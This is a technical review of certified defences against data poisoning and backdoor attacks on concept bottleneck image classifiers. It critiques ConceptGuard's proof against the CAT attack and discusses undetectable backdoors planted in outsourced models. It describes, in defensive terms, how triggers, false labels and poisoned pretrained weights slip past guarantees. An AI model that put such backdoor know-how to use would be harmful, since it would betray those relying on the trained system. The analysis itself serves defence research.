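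FullCert covers attackers who can change every training image slightly but not the labels. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) uses a threat model closer to the CAT attack, in which the attacker can change both the features and the labels of at most *n* rows in each training batch. For each parameter, the method finds the *n* rows that could move that parameter furthest if altered, and adds up their effects. These rows will rarely be the same for every parameter, which makes the intervals even wider.

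### How much the intervals can certify

The FullCert experiments use three-layer networks on two tasks with two classes each, where guessing would be right half the time. Two-Moons is an artificial set of points in a plane. These are the results for training from scratch:

| Dataset | Training examples | Change allowed to every feature, in training and at test time | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
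| Two-Moons | 1,000 | 0.001 | 75% |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 9,831 | 0.0001 | 60% |

The budget on MNIST is extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of the difference between neighbouring shades of grey in an ordinary image file. Certified accuracy was higher when Lorenz and colleagues first trained the network on 100 examples that the attacker could not alter, because this left less training to certify. In a separate test with two-layer networks on Two-Moons, average certified accuracy fell from 84% for changes of 0.0001 to 37% for changes of 0.1.

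Sosnin and colleagues tested larger networks and datasets, but kept the training short. On MNIST they reduced each image to 32 numbers and trained for three passes over the data, with all 60,000 images in each batch, so training took three steps. They compared the certified accuracy of their interval method under altered labels with that of DPA, the partition vote described earlier, and found no setting in which their method did better. DPA used 3,000 models for this, while the interval method needs only one.

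Sosnin and colleagues' most useful result comes from a classifier that separates normal from abnormal retina scans. It has two convolutional layers followed by a dense part. They first trained it without the rarest disease, Drusen, then fine-tuned only the dense part on suspect data, in batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing Drusen. With about 600 altered labels per batch, or 20% of the Drusen scans, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the model before fine-tuning. With fewer altered labels, the defender could prove that fine-tuning improved accuracy.

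Triggers were a much bigger problem. Even without poisoning, the certified accuracy fell below 50% when each pixel of the test scan was allowed to change by 0.009. Sosnin and colleagues note that bounding the effect of a changed test input more precisely would improve this result.

Two further findings are discouraging for a defence against CAT, which relabels images in tasks with up to 200 classes. In a small two-class example, changing five labels widened the bounds about as much as slightly changing the features of 200 rows. The bounds are also looser with many classes, because the usual loss function for such tasks is hard to enclose in an interval.

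Computing the intervals takes little time for a certified defence. Sosnin and colleagues found that a training step took 1.3 to 10 times as long as an ordinary one, whereas the noise-based methods often train a thousand models.

### Very wide networks

Another approach analyses a kernel method equivalent to the trained network, instead of following the training steps. A kernel method predicts from the similarity between the input and each training example. A neural network's training becomes more predictable as its layers get wider, and the equivalence holds in the limit of infinite width. The similarity measure, called the neural tangent kernel, can be calculated from the network's architecture. Depending on the loss function, the kernel method is a form of regression or a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by the widest possible margin.

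Gosch and colleagues (2024) use this in QPCert, a method that certifies predictions against attackers who change the features of training examples. QPCert starts from the attacker's problem of choosing the data that does the most damage after training. This is hard because it contains a second problem, the training. But training an SVM is a convex problem, so a fixed list of equations and inequalities describes exactly which solutions are optimal. QPCert adds these conditions to the attacker's problem, replaces the similarities with intervals, and passes the result to a standard solver for integer programs. The prediction is safe if the predicted class keeps a positive margin even in the worst case.

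QPCert covers backdoors, since the attacker may also change the features of the test input, but it does not cover altered labels. It becomes slow as the number of labelled examples grows, so Gosch and colleagues applied it to graphs with only a few labelled nodes.

LabelCert, a related method for altered labels, handles only a few hundred training examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) made it fast enough for ordinary image datasets. The paper shows that with strong enough regularisation, which limits the influence of any single example, an SVM gives every training example the same weight whatever its label. The score is again a sum over the training labels, and flipping the largest terms first gives the exact answer, as in the five-row example. On CIFAR-10, this certified some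 predictions against up to 1,000 altered labels, or 2% of the training set.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combined their method with voting. DPA assumes that one altered row can change any model's vote, so it guarantees the result of the earlier 34-to-12 vote against only eleven altered labels, with ties going to the winner. If the defender can prove that each model needs at least three altered labels to change its vote, an attacker must alter at least 36 labels to change twelve votes, so the result is guaranteed against 35.

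This reduces the need for many small parts. With one kind of wide network on CIFAR-10, ten parts gave a median certificate of 219 altered labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. Mohgaonkar and colleagues present this as evidence that heavy partitioning is unnecessary, but both figures are for their own networks. Levine and Feizi had reached a median of 392 with 1,000 parts and ordinary networks, even though they counted all test images and Mohgaonkar and colleagues counted only correctly classified ones. The newer method needs far fewer models, but these results don't show that it gives a larger certificate than the best partition vote.

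All of these kernel certificates are exact or valid with certainty only for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has width *w*, the outputs differ from those of the kernel method by at most a constant times ln(*w*)/√*w*, with high probability. This bound shrinks slowly, falling only about sixteenfold as the width grows from 1,000 to one million.

These limits are one reason Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) went back to voting in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. Their models classify the nodes of a graph, and the attacker may change both the labels and the links between nodes. Splitting the labels among many models works badly here because there are so few labels. On Cora-ML, a standard graph dataset, splitting them into 80 parts left each model with about ten, and accuracy fell from 79% for a single network to about 40%.

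To make up for the shortage of labels, they let each model create more for itself. The model first spreads its few labels along the links to neighbouring nodes, then adds its own most confident predictions. This brought accuracy back to about 80% when only labels were under attack. The guarantee still holds because the created labels in each part depend only on the real labels in that part. Labels would be similarly scarce for the CUB bird photographs, since splitting them into 50 parts would leave about 236 images per part for 200 species.

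### Why the label head is the easier half

The label head of a CBM is much more like the simple models at the start of this section than the image encoder is. Under independent training, it learns from a fixed table of zeros and ones, which a decision tree could use just as well. The image encoder's many layers and many training steps both widen the intervals.

A linear head also doesn't need the assumption of infinite width, because the results for regression and SVMs hold for any kernel. For a linear model, the kernel of two rows of zeros and ones is the number of concepts present in both rows. With the strongly regularised SVM, each training photograph in effect adds the number of concepts it shares with the input to the score of its own species.

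The worst trigger is also easy to find. The lead of "cardinal" over "crow" is a sum with one term per concept, so a certifier can calculate how much of the lead overwriting each concept could remove, then add up the twenty largest amounts. FullCert's threat model would not fit here, because it limits how much each feature changes but not how many features change. A limit that allowed any concept to go from zero to one would let the attacker rewrite the whole vector.

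None of the kernel certificates covers CAT, which alters both the concept annotations and the labels of the same rows. Mohgaonkar and colleagues assume that only labels change, and QPCert handles only changes to features. The interval method of Sosnin and colleagues allows both kinds of change, but its bounds are much looser.

At an injection rate of 5%, even a better proof could not certify predictions for an average CUB or AwA class against every possible choice of altered rows. A CUB species makes up only about 0.5% of the dataset, and an average AwA class about 2%, so an attacker who chooses the rows could relabel every cardinal in the training data as a crow. A classifier that has never seen the label "cardinal" can't be expected to predict it. To certify predictions at that rate, a defender has to assume something more about the attacker, for example that the altered rows are spread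 over many classes.

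## What does ConceptGuard prove, and what does its proof leave out?

ConceptGuard appears to be the only published attempt at a backdoor certificate for a concept bottleneck model (CBM). It splits the concepts into groups, trains a separate model on each group, and takes a majority vote, much as Feature Partition Aggregation (FPA) does with pixels. A trigger that changes only a few concepts can therefore affect only a few of the models.

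Lai and colleagues tested ConceptGuard against triggers of 20 concepts on birds and 17 on animals, but their theorem can cover triggers of at most two and three concepts respectively. The proof also doesn't account for the false labels that the CAT attack adds along with the trigger, and these labels reach every model. ConceptGuard did lower the attack success rate (ASR) in most tests, so it may still be useful as an empirical defence.

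### One model for each group of concepts

ConceptGuard works in four steps:

1. Convert the name of each concept into a text embedding, a list of numbers that places names with similar meanings close together.
2. Sort the concepts into *m* groups with *k*-means, a standard clustering algorithm, so that related concepts tend to land in the same group.
3. Train one CBM per group. Each of these sub-models learns from every training image and every label, but only from the annotations for its own concepts.
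4. Let the sub-models vote on each input, and output the label with the most votes. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

Lai and colleagues rewrote the concept names before clustering them. On the CUB bird photographs, "has_bill_shape::dagger" became "Bill shape is dagger". On Animals with Attributes (AwA), where most names are single words, GPT-4 expanded "meat" into a sentence about what the animal eats. They divided the 116 bird concepts into four groups, averaging 29 concepts each, and the 85 animal concepts into six groups, averaging about 14 each.

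The paper illustrates the idea with three groups and the trigger "olive eyes". Only one sub-model receives that concept. Even if it learns that olive eyes mean "crow", the other two can outvote it.

Each sub-model has its own ResNet-50 image encoder and small label head, which are trained jointly. The computation needed for training therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups, which Lai and colleagues list as a limitation. They also warn that grouping concepts by meaning may work poorly in specialised fields, where related concepts may not have similar names.

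ConceptGuard groups concepts by meaning, but its proof works for any grouping that the attacker can't influence. CAT changes annotations, not concept names, so it can't influence groups based on those names. Lai and colleagues did not compare their groups with random ones. FPA did better when each model's pixels were spread evenly over the image, so putting all the wing colours into one group may make ConceptGuard's sub-models weaker than they need to be.

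### Triggers of one or two concepts

ConceptGuard's first theorem uses the formula from Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), with trigger concepts in place of altered rows. The certified size is the winning label's lead over its closest rival, minus one vote if the rival would win a tie, then halved and rounded down. Labels with no votes also count as rivals. No label can lead by more than *m* votes, so the certified size can't exceed *m*/2.

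These are the possible results for the four sub-models on CUB. Class 0 is the first species on the list and wins every tie:

| Votes | Certified size if class 0 wins | Certified size if another class wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 to 1 | 1 | 1 or 0, depending on who would win a tie |
| 2 to 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 2 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum of two concepts therefore applies to only one species, class 0. For any of the other 199, an attacker who controls two sub-models can make both vote for class 0, which then wins the tie. On AwA, with six sub-models, a unanimous vote certifies three concepts for class 0 and two for every other class.

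Lai and colleagues tried at most ten groups, which can certify a prediction against triggers of no more than five concepts. On CUB, every trigger they report had at least twelve. To cover a trigger of 20 concepts on CUB, ConceptGuard would need a unanimous vote and at least 40 groups, or 41 for any species other than class 0. Each sub-model would then have to recognise 200 species from about three concepts.

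Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the size of trigger covered may vary between datasets, but they do not mention the *m*/2 ceiling.

The vote could cover a large trigger if the trigger's concepts were concentrated in few enough groups. The proof depends on the number of groups that contain a trigger concept, so twenty concepts in one group can corrupt only one sub-model. Grouping by meaning makes this more likely for a trigger made up entirely of, say, wing colours, but CAT and CAT+ don't choose trigger concepts by meaning. Twenty concepts chosen at random from four equal groups would include at least one from every group more than 99% of the time. Lai and colleagues don't report how their triggers were spread over the groups.

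The guarantee also limits users' ability to correct a CBM's mistakes. For example, a radiologist who corrects a false bone spur changes at most one vote. If the certified size is one or more, the correction can't change the label, even when the label is wrong.

### The missing certified accuracy

Lai and colleagues define certified accuracy but report no value for it, though their other results allow a rough estimate. With clean training data, the four CUB sub-models classified 77.61%, 78.49%, 81.34% and 77.67% of the test photographs correctly, an average of 3.15 correct votes per photograph. The combined vote was correct for 83.03% of the photographs.

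Where the vote was wrong, at most two sub-models were right. If two were right on each of those photographs and three on each of the others, the average would be 2.83 correct votes. The actual average is 0.32 higher, and only photographs that all four sub-models got right can make up the difference. Each of these adds one vote, so all four were right on at least 32% of the photographs.

Certified accuracy on CUB for a one-concept trigger therefore lies between 32% and 83%. For two concepts it is at most about 0.5%, the share of photographs that show class 0, and for three or more it is zero. Certified accuracy is higher on AwA because the sub-models agree more often, and the same calculation gives at least 53% for two-concept triggers. All these estimates assume the theorem is valid, which depends on what the attacker does to the labels.

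A second theorem raises certified accuracy by considering all test inputs together. The first theorem lets the attacker corrupt a different set of groups for every photograph, but a real trigger contains the same concepts each time and so sits in the same groups. Take three sub-models and three photographs, and suppose that a different sub-model is wrong about each photograph:

| | Sub-model 1 | Sub-model 2 | Sub-model 3 |
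|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | right | right | wrong |
| Photograph 2 | wrong | right | right |
| Photograph 3 | right | wrong | right |

None of the photographs has a certificate when considered separately, because corrupting one correct sub-model can change any of the three labels. But corrupting sub-model 1 can't change the label of photograph 2, since that sub-model was already wrong about it. Each of the other two sub-models was also wrong about a photograph, so at least one photograph always keeps its correct label. The second theorem repeats this check for every set of groups the trigger might reach and takes the worst result. With four groups and a one-concept trigger, there are only four sets to check.

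The paper's text is a better guide to computing this figure than its pseudocode, which contains two errors. One algorithm misplaces the division by the number of test images, so it would return almost zero. Another takes a majority vote over the sets of corrupted groups instead of taking the worst case.

ConceptGuard does not seem to have been through peer review, which might have caught such slips. As of April 2026, the website of Yu Huang, who co-wrote the paper, listed it only as a preprint, and there appears to be no revised version.

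### How well ConceptGuard stopped the attacks

The main experiments used an injection rate of 5%, with triggers of 20 concepts on CUB and 17 on AwA. Clean accuracy again means accuracy on inputs without a trigger.

| Dataset and attack | ASR, ordinary CBM | ASR, ConceptGuard | Clean accuracy, ordinary CBM | Clean accuracy, ConceptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, CAT | 44.66% | 11.55% | 78.01% | 78.75% |
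| CUB, CAT+ | 89.68% | 17.16% | 78.66% | 78.56% |
| AwA, CAT | 48.24% | 13.68% | 87.86% | 91.20% |
| AwA, CAT+ | 63.81% | 9.24% | 88.32% | 91.21% |

These are large reductions, with almost no loss of accuracy. (Another table in the paper lists ConceptGuard's clean accuracy on AwA as one point lower.) Lai and colleagues describe the reductions as "certified guarantees", but they were measured on two particular attacks, with triggers far larger than the certified size.

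The improvement probably occurs because each sub-model is trained on only part of the trigger. If a trigger's twenty concepts are spread evenly over four groups, each sub-model gets five of them, and smaller triggers tend to work less well. The attack must then succeed on several sub-models to change the vote.

Without an attack, ConceptGuard was slightly more accurate than the ordinary CBM on CUB (83.03% against 81.65%). Lai and colleagues credit their framework, but voting among several networks often improves accuracy by itself. Comparing ConceptGuard with four ordinary CBMs that each use all the concepts would be fairer, and would also show how much of the fall in ASR comes from splitting the concepts.

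The results depend heavily on the number of groups. These are the success rates at an injection rate of 5%, rounded to whole percentages. Each column is a number of groups, and one group means no defence:

| Dataset and attack | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, CAT | 45% | 31% | 12% | 26% | 24% | 15% | 18% | 15% | 10% |
| CUB, CAT+ | 90% | 43% | 17% | 17% | 20% | 25% | 31% | 25% | 19% |
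| AwA, CAT | 48% | 29% | 49% | 11% | 14% | 18% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| AwA, CAT+ | 64% | 58% | 5% | 68% | 9% | 6% | 6% | 10% | 5% |

On AwA, the ASR of CAT+ is 5% with four groups, 68% with five and 9% with six. The ASR with five groups is slightly higher than against an undefended model. Changing the number of groups also changes which concepts are grouped together, so the result may depend on how the trigger concepts are divided among the groups. A defender can't use these measurements to avoid the bad settings, because measuring the ASR requires knowing the trigger.

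ConceptGuard is also weaker against heavier poisoning. At an injection rate of 10% on CUB, the ASR of CAT+ stayed between 28% and 57%, whatever the number of groups. With four groups and the same injection rate, it varied with the trigger size as follows:

| Trigger size | CAT, ordinary CBM | CAT, ConceptGuard | CAT+, ordinary CBM | CAT+, ConceptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 38.08% | 27.55% | 68.49% | 44.69% |
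| 15 | 38.72% | 30.53% | 47.29% | 43.84% |
| 17 | 61.28% | 20.32% | 71.20% | 31.21% |
| 20 | 60.48% | 38.50% | 92.40% | 34.21% |
| 23 | 47.02% | 48.20% | 86.90% | 40.49% |

ConceptGuard made no real difference against CAT with 23 concepts. It also did not help at an injection rate of 2%, where the attack success rate was 20.42% without it and 23.28% with it.

Small differences like these may be noise, since the paper reports no repeated runs. The undefended results also vary a lot between this team's two papers. For CAT+ on AwA, with the same trigger size and injection rate, the ConceptGuard paper gives an ASR of 63.81% and the April 2026 version of the CAT paper gives 45.37%. Increases of one to four points therefore don't show that ConceptGuard makes an attack stronger, only that it can fail to weaken one.

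Lai and colleagues also tested 13 other target classes on CUB. With ConceptGuard, the ASR ranged from 4% to 25% for CAT and from 10% to 31% for CAT+. These results are good, but the comparison with undefended models is probably unfair, because the table seems to compare ConceptGuard under lighter poisoning with ordinary CBMs under heavier poisoning. The paper gives the injection rate as 5%, yet the undefended models have a clean accuracy of about 75%, which matches the team's other results at 10%. The highest undefended ASR, 95.11%, is also the highest value in the CAT paper's test of target classes at 10%. ConceptGuard's clean accuracy of about 80% fits a rate of 5%.

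None of these attacks was designed to beat ConceptGuard. CAT and CAT+ choose their concepts without regard to the groups. An attacker who knows the concept names could repeat the clustering and pick a few strong concepts from every group, but the paper doesn't test this.

### False labels reach every group

The proof relies on the claim that a trigger of *r* concepts corrupts at most *r* groups. This is true of the concept annotations, because each concept belongs to one group. But CAT also changes the labels of the rows it alters, and every sub-model trains on those labels.

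Suppose, as an extreme case, that the trigger is just "olive eyes", and the attacker plants it in 90% of the training rows and relabels them all as crows. Only one of the four sub-models learns from altered annotations, but at least 90% of the training labels are "crow" for all four. They would probably all call almost any bird a crow, with or without olive eyes. The theorem sets no limit on the injection rate, so it would still certify a cardinal on which all four sub-models had agreed when trained on clean data.

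Whether this refutes the theorem depends on what the attacked model is compared with. Lai and colleagues describe the reference data as the original dataset without any trigger. This most naturally means that its labels are correct, in which case the proof fails, because the false labels in the attacked data can change every sub-model.

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives an almost identical proof for text classifiers, with words in place of concepts, but defines the reference data more carefully. For attacks that change labels, the reference data is the clean dataset with a random share of the rows relabelled as the target class and the texts unchanged, so the reference model learns from false labels too.

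With that definition, ConceptGuard's proof works. A group without trigger concepts has exactly the same images, annotations and labels in the attacked dataset as in the reference dataset, so its sub-model should be the same. (This also requires repeatable training. Pei and colleagues fix the random seed for this reason, while the ConceptGuard paper doesn't mention one.)

The guarantee is then much weaker than it sounds because, as with FPA, it doesn't cover the harm done by the false labels. If relabelling alone has caused the sub-models to classify cardinals as crows, the certified label for a cardinal is "crow".

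Certified accuracy also becomes harder to interpret. In their experiments on relabelling attacks, Pei and colleagues relabelled random rows to a chosen target class at a chosen injection rate, then computed certified accuracy from models trained on the resulting data. This shows how much accuracy remains after one random relabelling, but an attacker who picks the rows deliberately could reduce it further.

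The accuracy of the CUB sub-models is consistent with the concern about labels. When Lai and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data, all four sub-models lost between 4.1 and 5.7 points of accuracy on clean photographs. This doesn't prove that the labels were responsible, because a 20-concept trigger probably included concepts from all four groups. A better test would relabel the same birds without changing their concept annotations and check whether the sub-models lose as much accuracy.

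FPA has the same weakness, and Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest fixing it by dividing the training rows among the models as well as the features. Each changed label then affects only one model, and the vote can withstand changed features and changed labels up to a combined limit. A variant divides only the labels, so each model can still learn from the other rows as unlabelled examples.

This would make ConceptGuard's proof valid for false labels, but the certificates would be far too small to cover CAT. At an injection rate of 5%, the attack relabels about 930 training images on AwA. Even if every concept had its own group, there would be only 85 sub-models, and the vote could cover at most 42 changes. Each sub-model would also have only one concept and about 220 labelled images to learn to tell 50 animals apart.

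### Which attackers the theorem does cover

If the attacker leaves the labels alone, the reference dataset is the clean one, and ConceptGuard's theorem proves the full backdoor condition for concept vectors. The attacker may rewrite the annotations for a few concepts in every training row and change the same concepts in the test vector. If the number of concepts is within the certified size, the classifier still predicts the label that clean training would have given. This guarantee covers a clean-label version of CAT, but not the version that Lai and colleagues tested.

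However, a deployed CBM takes an image as input, and the theorem doesn't limit what a change to the image can do. Every sub-model runs its own encoder on the whole image, so one small pattern could change concepts in all the groups at once. Lai and colleagues attacked an undefended CBM through altered photographs, but nobody seems to have tried the same attack on ConceptGuard.

The vote does give a guarantee from image to label against an attacker who poisons only annotations. Lai and colleagues don't state this result, but it follows from the same count because the sub-models don't share an encoder. If nobody has tampered with a group's images, annotations or labels, its whole sub-model is the same as it would be after clean training, and so is its vote on any photograph.

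A realistic example is a dishonest team of crowd workers that marks the wing colours for the entire CUB dataset, while other people supply the images and species labels. If all the wing colours are in one group, the team can change only one of the four votes, however many wing colours it falsifies. Any label with a certified size of at least one is therefore safe from the team's tampering.

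## Why do the existing certificates not carry over to concept-based classifiers?

ConceptGuard can protect a label against dishonest annotators, but no published method gives a concept bottleneck model (CBM) a useful guarantee against CAT. CAT alters concept annotations and labels together, and later needs a trigger in the photograph to take effect. For ordinary classifiers, defences based on voting, random noise or bounds on training each protect against part of such an attack.

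Some obstacles to certifying a whole concept-based classifier are fundamental. No certificate can cover triggers large enough to turn one species' concepts into another's, and no method that learns only from the training data can withstand the injection rates used for CAT if the attacker picks the most damaging rows. Leaky concept scores and pretrained encoders mainly make certification more demanding, not impossible. Existing proofs could handle the three kinds of data a CBM learns from, but this problem has mostly been neglected. The theory of undetectable backdoors does not rule out certificates for a defender who controls the training.

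### Faint changes that are large in pixels

Most certificates limit the size of a trigger, but in a CBM that size can be measured in pixels or in concepts, and a change that is small by one measure can be large by the other. Lai and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.4 decibels for the altered photographs in the image-to-label test of CAT+, so a typical colour value changed by about 2.4% of its range, or six of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

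A viewer would hardly notice this change. But each photograph has 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, so the whole change has a length of about 10.6. Even if 1,000 noisy copies of the photograph all got the same label, a defender could certify that label against a change of this length only by using noise with a standard deviation of about 4.3. That is more than four times the range from black to white, and it would completely obscure the bird.

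Counting changed concepts avoids this problem but has another limit. Suppose the concept vectors of a cardinal and a crow differ in 40 places. An attacker can overwrite 20 of those concepts in the cardinal's vector and the other 20 in the crow's, which makes the two vectors identical. The label head gives identical vectors the same label, so it can't be certified against all 20-concept triggers for both birds. Certifying both would require their vectors to differ in at least 41 of the 116 concepts. Closely related CUB species, such as two gulls or two sparrows, probably differ in far fewer. This limit applies to every label head, however the defender trains it.

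### Triggers that are real objects

A trigger can be part of the scene itself rather than a pattern of altered pixels. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* distinguishes physical triggers, which are real objects placed in the scene, from semantic triggers, which already occur in some ordinary inputs, such as a car in a rare colour. Certificates for small changes to the input don't cover either kind.

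This is less of an obstacle for semantic triggers. If the attacker waits for a bird that happens to have the chosen feature, nobody has changed the test input, so *x*′ = *x*. The backdoor condition then only requires that poisoning does not change the label of *x*, which row voting can prove without any measure of trigger size.

Physical triggers are harder to certify against. A coloured ring on a bird's leg might cover 20 × 20 pixels. Feature Partition Aggregation, which splits the pixels among its models, would need at least 800 models and a unanimous vote to certify a prediction against 400 changed pixels. Each model would have to distinguish 200 species using about 82 scattered pixels.

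A wider limit also allows changes that *should* alter the label. *Blind Backdoors* gives the example of adding a short line to the top of a handwritten "1", which turns it into a "7". In a CBM this problem arises for every concept, since an edit that gives a bird red wings should change the value of "red wings".

*Interpretable but Fragile* offers a partial answer by counting changed concepts rather than pixels. It uses an image generator with its own layer of named concepts, 15 of them for CUB. The method flips each concept with a fixed probability, generates an image from each altered concept vector, and takes the most common label. The resulting certificate covers any change to a given number of concepts, however many pixels the change affects. At a flip rate of 10%, one of the settings tested, the winning label needs 94.4% of the votes for the certificate to cover one changed concept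 and 99.4% for two, by the calculation used earlier for BagFlip.

This guarantee covers the path from attributes through the picture to the label, which no pixel limit does. However, it applies only to generated pictures and to attributes that the generator can draw, so it would exclude a leg ring. It also assumes that nobody has poisoned the classifier.

### Three kinds of training data

An attacker can change the images, concept annotations or labels in a concept bottleneck model's training set. Most certificates guarantee robustness to limited changes in only one or two of these. RAB covers images, LabelCert covers labels, and ConceptGuard covers annotations but assumes that the labels are correct.

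Row voting doesn't have this problem, because its proof holds no matter what an altered row contains. The proof also treats each model as a black box, so each voter can be a complete CBM, whether the defender trains its encoder and label head jointly or separately.

The framework of Rose and Oprea could also be extended. None of its four limits covers concept annotations, but the defender can choose how to measure distance, so the annotation and the species could be combined into one long label. Its proof treats training and prediction as a single function, which can include joint training. Nobody seems to have worked out this version. The proof is missing because of neglect, though the noise needed to protect 200 possible species might make this version useless in practice.

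Joint training is a greater obstacle for methods that certify only the label head, because false labels then also affect the encoder. An attacker who changes only labels can therefore alter the concept values of photographs whose own rows are untouched. A certificate that covers up to fifty altered rows in the label head's training data would no longer apply, because thousands of the head's inputs might have changed slightly.

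Independent training blocks this path, but it was about four points less accurate than joint training in Koh and colleagues' experiments on CUB.

### Thirty photographs of each species

The standard split of CUB has 5,994 training photographs, about 30 per species. At an injection rate of 5%, CAT alters about 300 of them. A partition vote can certify at most half as many altered rows as it has models, so the defender needs at least 600 models, all of which vote for the right species. These are the smallest possible numbers for both datasets:

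| Dataset | Injection rate | Altered rows | Models needed | Training images per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 200 classes | 2% | 120 | 240 | 25 |
| CUB, 200 classes | 5% | 300 | 600 | 10 |
| AwA, 50 classes | 2% | 373 | 746 | 25 |
| AwA, 50 classes | 5% | 933 | 1,866 | 10 |

The number of images per model depends only on the injection rate, so a larger dataset of the same kind would not change it. Ten photographs show at most ten species, and a model trained on them normally can't predict any others.

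This limits the certificate, however many models the defender trains. The 30 cardinal images in the training set can reach at most 30 models, so "cardinal" can get at most 30 votes, and the certificate for a cardinal can't exceed 15 altered rows, or 0.25% of the training set. For an average AwA class, with about 373 images, the limit is 186 rows, or 1%. The formula for bagging gives the same percentages. All the injection rates in the table exceed these limits.

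Better learning methods can bring a defence closer to the ceiling. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* reports that stronger data augmentation, which trains on distorted copies of the images, let models reach the same accuracy with half as many images on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as many on the GTSRB traffic signs. It also roughly doubled the partition vote's certificates on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled them on GTSRB, at similar accuracy. But distorted copies of images from one class, such as crows, don't teach a model the label of another, such as cardinals.

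A different kind of certificate would not help much against the worst attacks. Under the conjecture described earlier, no defence can tolerate more than about *N*/*n* poisoned rows out of *N*, where *n* is the number of clean rows needed to learn the task. The paper proves this for several simple tasks. In one, a perfect feature extractor has already grouped the inputs by class, and the learner only has to learn which label belongs to each group. A label head with a perfect concept encoder has much the same task. For this task with *k* classes, the paper proves that poisoning a share of the data proportional to 1/*k* is enough to break any learner.

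If an attacker relabels 15 of the 30 cardinals as crows and 15 of the 30 crows as cardinals, both groups have the same mixture of labels. The training data then no longer shows which group is which, and a learner without outside information about birds can do no better than chance at telling which is which. This attack alters 30 rows, or 0.5% of the training set. CAT alters four times as many at an injection rate of 2% and ten times as many at 5%.

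This obstacle is fundamental only against an attacker who chooses the worst rows for a particular bird. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) objects that the conjecture may overestimate attacks on many inputs, because different inputs may require different poisoned rows. CAT picks its rows at random, so at a 5% poisoning rate it relabels only one or two of the 30 cardinals, which leaves plenty of correct ones to learn from. A certificate remains possible in principle if the defender assumes, as suggested earlier, that the altered rows are spread out in this way.

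Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* that defenders often cannot put a limit on the number of poisoned rows, because one attacker can pose as many contributors. They also note that the number a defence can tolerate may be as low as 0.1% of the dataset, which would be six photographs for CUB.

### Concept scores that carry more than concepts

Leakage means that concept scores carry information about the label beyond the concepts they are named after. An encoder might score "red wings" at 0.81 for cardinals and 0.83 for tanagers. Both scores mean that the wings are red, but the label head can use the difference to tell the species apart. The audit of CUB by Saralajew and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that something like this is common.

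Leakage undermines any certificate that counts changed concepts. A certificate for triggers of twenty concepts covers any change to twenty of the 116 scores, but no change to the other 96. An image pattern that moves all 116 scores by 0.02 would leave every concept the same in the ordinary sense, yet the certificate would not cover it. If the label head depends on such small differences, the pattern might change the label.

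The experiments in *Interpretable but Fragile* fit this concern. On CUB, the number of concepts that changed in the generated picture poorly predicted whether the CBM's label would change. The distance its raw concept scores moved was a better predictor. The paper gives a different explanation, that some concepts matter more to the task than others, but the two explanations could both be true.

A defender can round every score to zero or one before it reaches the label head. This removes the small differences but not every form of leakage, and it probably lowers accuracy somewhat. Eight zeros and ones can distinguish 256 cases, so an encoder could in theory encode the species by giving wrong values to eight concepts. Newer variants that represent each concept by a whole vector of numbers can carry more hidden information. Baniecki and Biecek suggested that attacks on CBMs could target the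 part that produces these vectors.

### Encoders trained on somebody else's data

A few thousand bird photographs are not enough to train a good image encoder from scratch, so Lai and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet-50. The defender usually has no control over such a network's pretraining data.

To include this data in the backdoor condition, write *P* for the pretraining data and *F*(*P*, *D*, *x*) for the resulting label. The certificates described so far can prove at best that

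*F*(*P*, *D*′, *x*′) = *F*(*P*, *D*, *x*)

with the same *P* on both sides. If an attacker has poisoned *P*, the "clean" model on the right-hand side may already contain a backdoor.

Row voting does not protect against a backdoor in the pretrained weights. If 600 models all start from the same weights, the backdoor can change all 600 votes at once, even though each model is then trained on different bird photographs. The vote may be unanimous, which would give the wrong label the largest possible certificate against changes to the bird data.

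A defender could in principle avoid this by pretraining each model on its own share of a large image collection, or by using untrained image features, as in the main nearest-neighbour experiments. But pretraining hundreds of networks takes a lot of computation, and untrained features would probably be too weak for 200 species. Pretraining also lets a model learn from very few labelled photographs, so giving it up makes the shortage of data worse.

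### Backdoors that no inspection can find

A defender who can't repeat the pretraining can inspect the finished encoder instead, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that inspection can fail completely. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application so that the classifier approves it.

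They proved two main results, both under standard cryptographic assumptions. The first is that, for any classifier, someone without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored version and the original give different answers. The second is stronger but covers only certain networks with a single hidden layer of random features. For these, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data. To plant this backdoor, the company only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training.

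This limits which finished models can be certified. Suppose an efficient test could prove that an honestly trained network has no small triggers. The test can't distinguish this network from its backdoored twin, so it would falsely certify the twin too. An efficient test that never gives a false proof therefore can't certify either network.

The result does not apply when the defender trains the model and chooses the random numbers, and only the data is suspect. Voting and noisy training are designed for this situation. To limit the danger when an outside company trains the model, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could verify the company's computation and supply the random numbers. The client could also apply randomized smoothing to each test input, which neutralises any trigger that is small compared with the noise, even in a maliciously designed network. But an attacker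 who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger.

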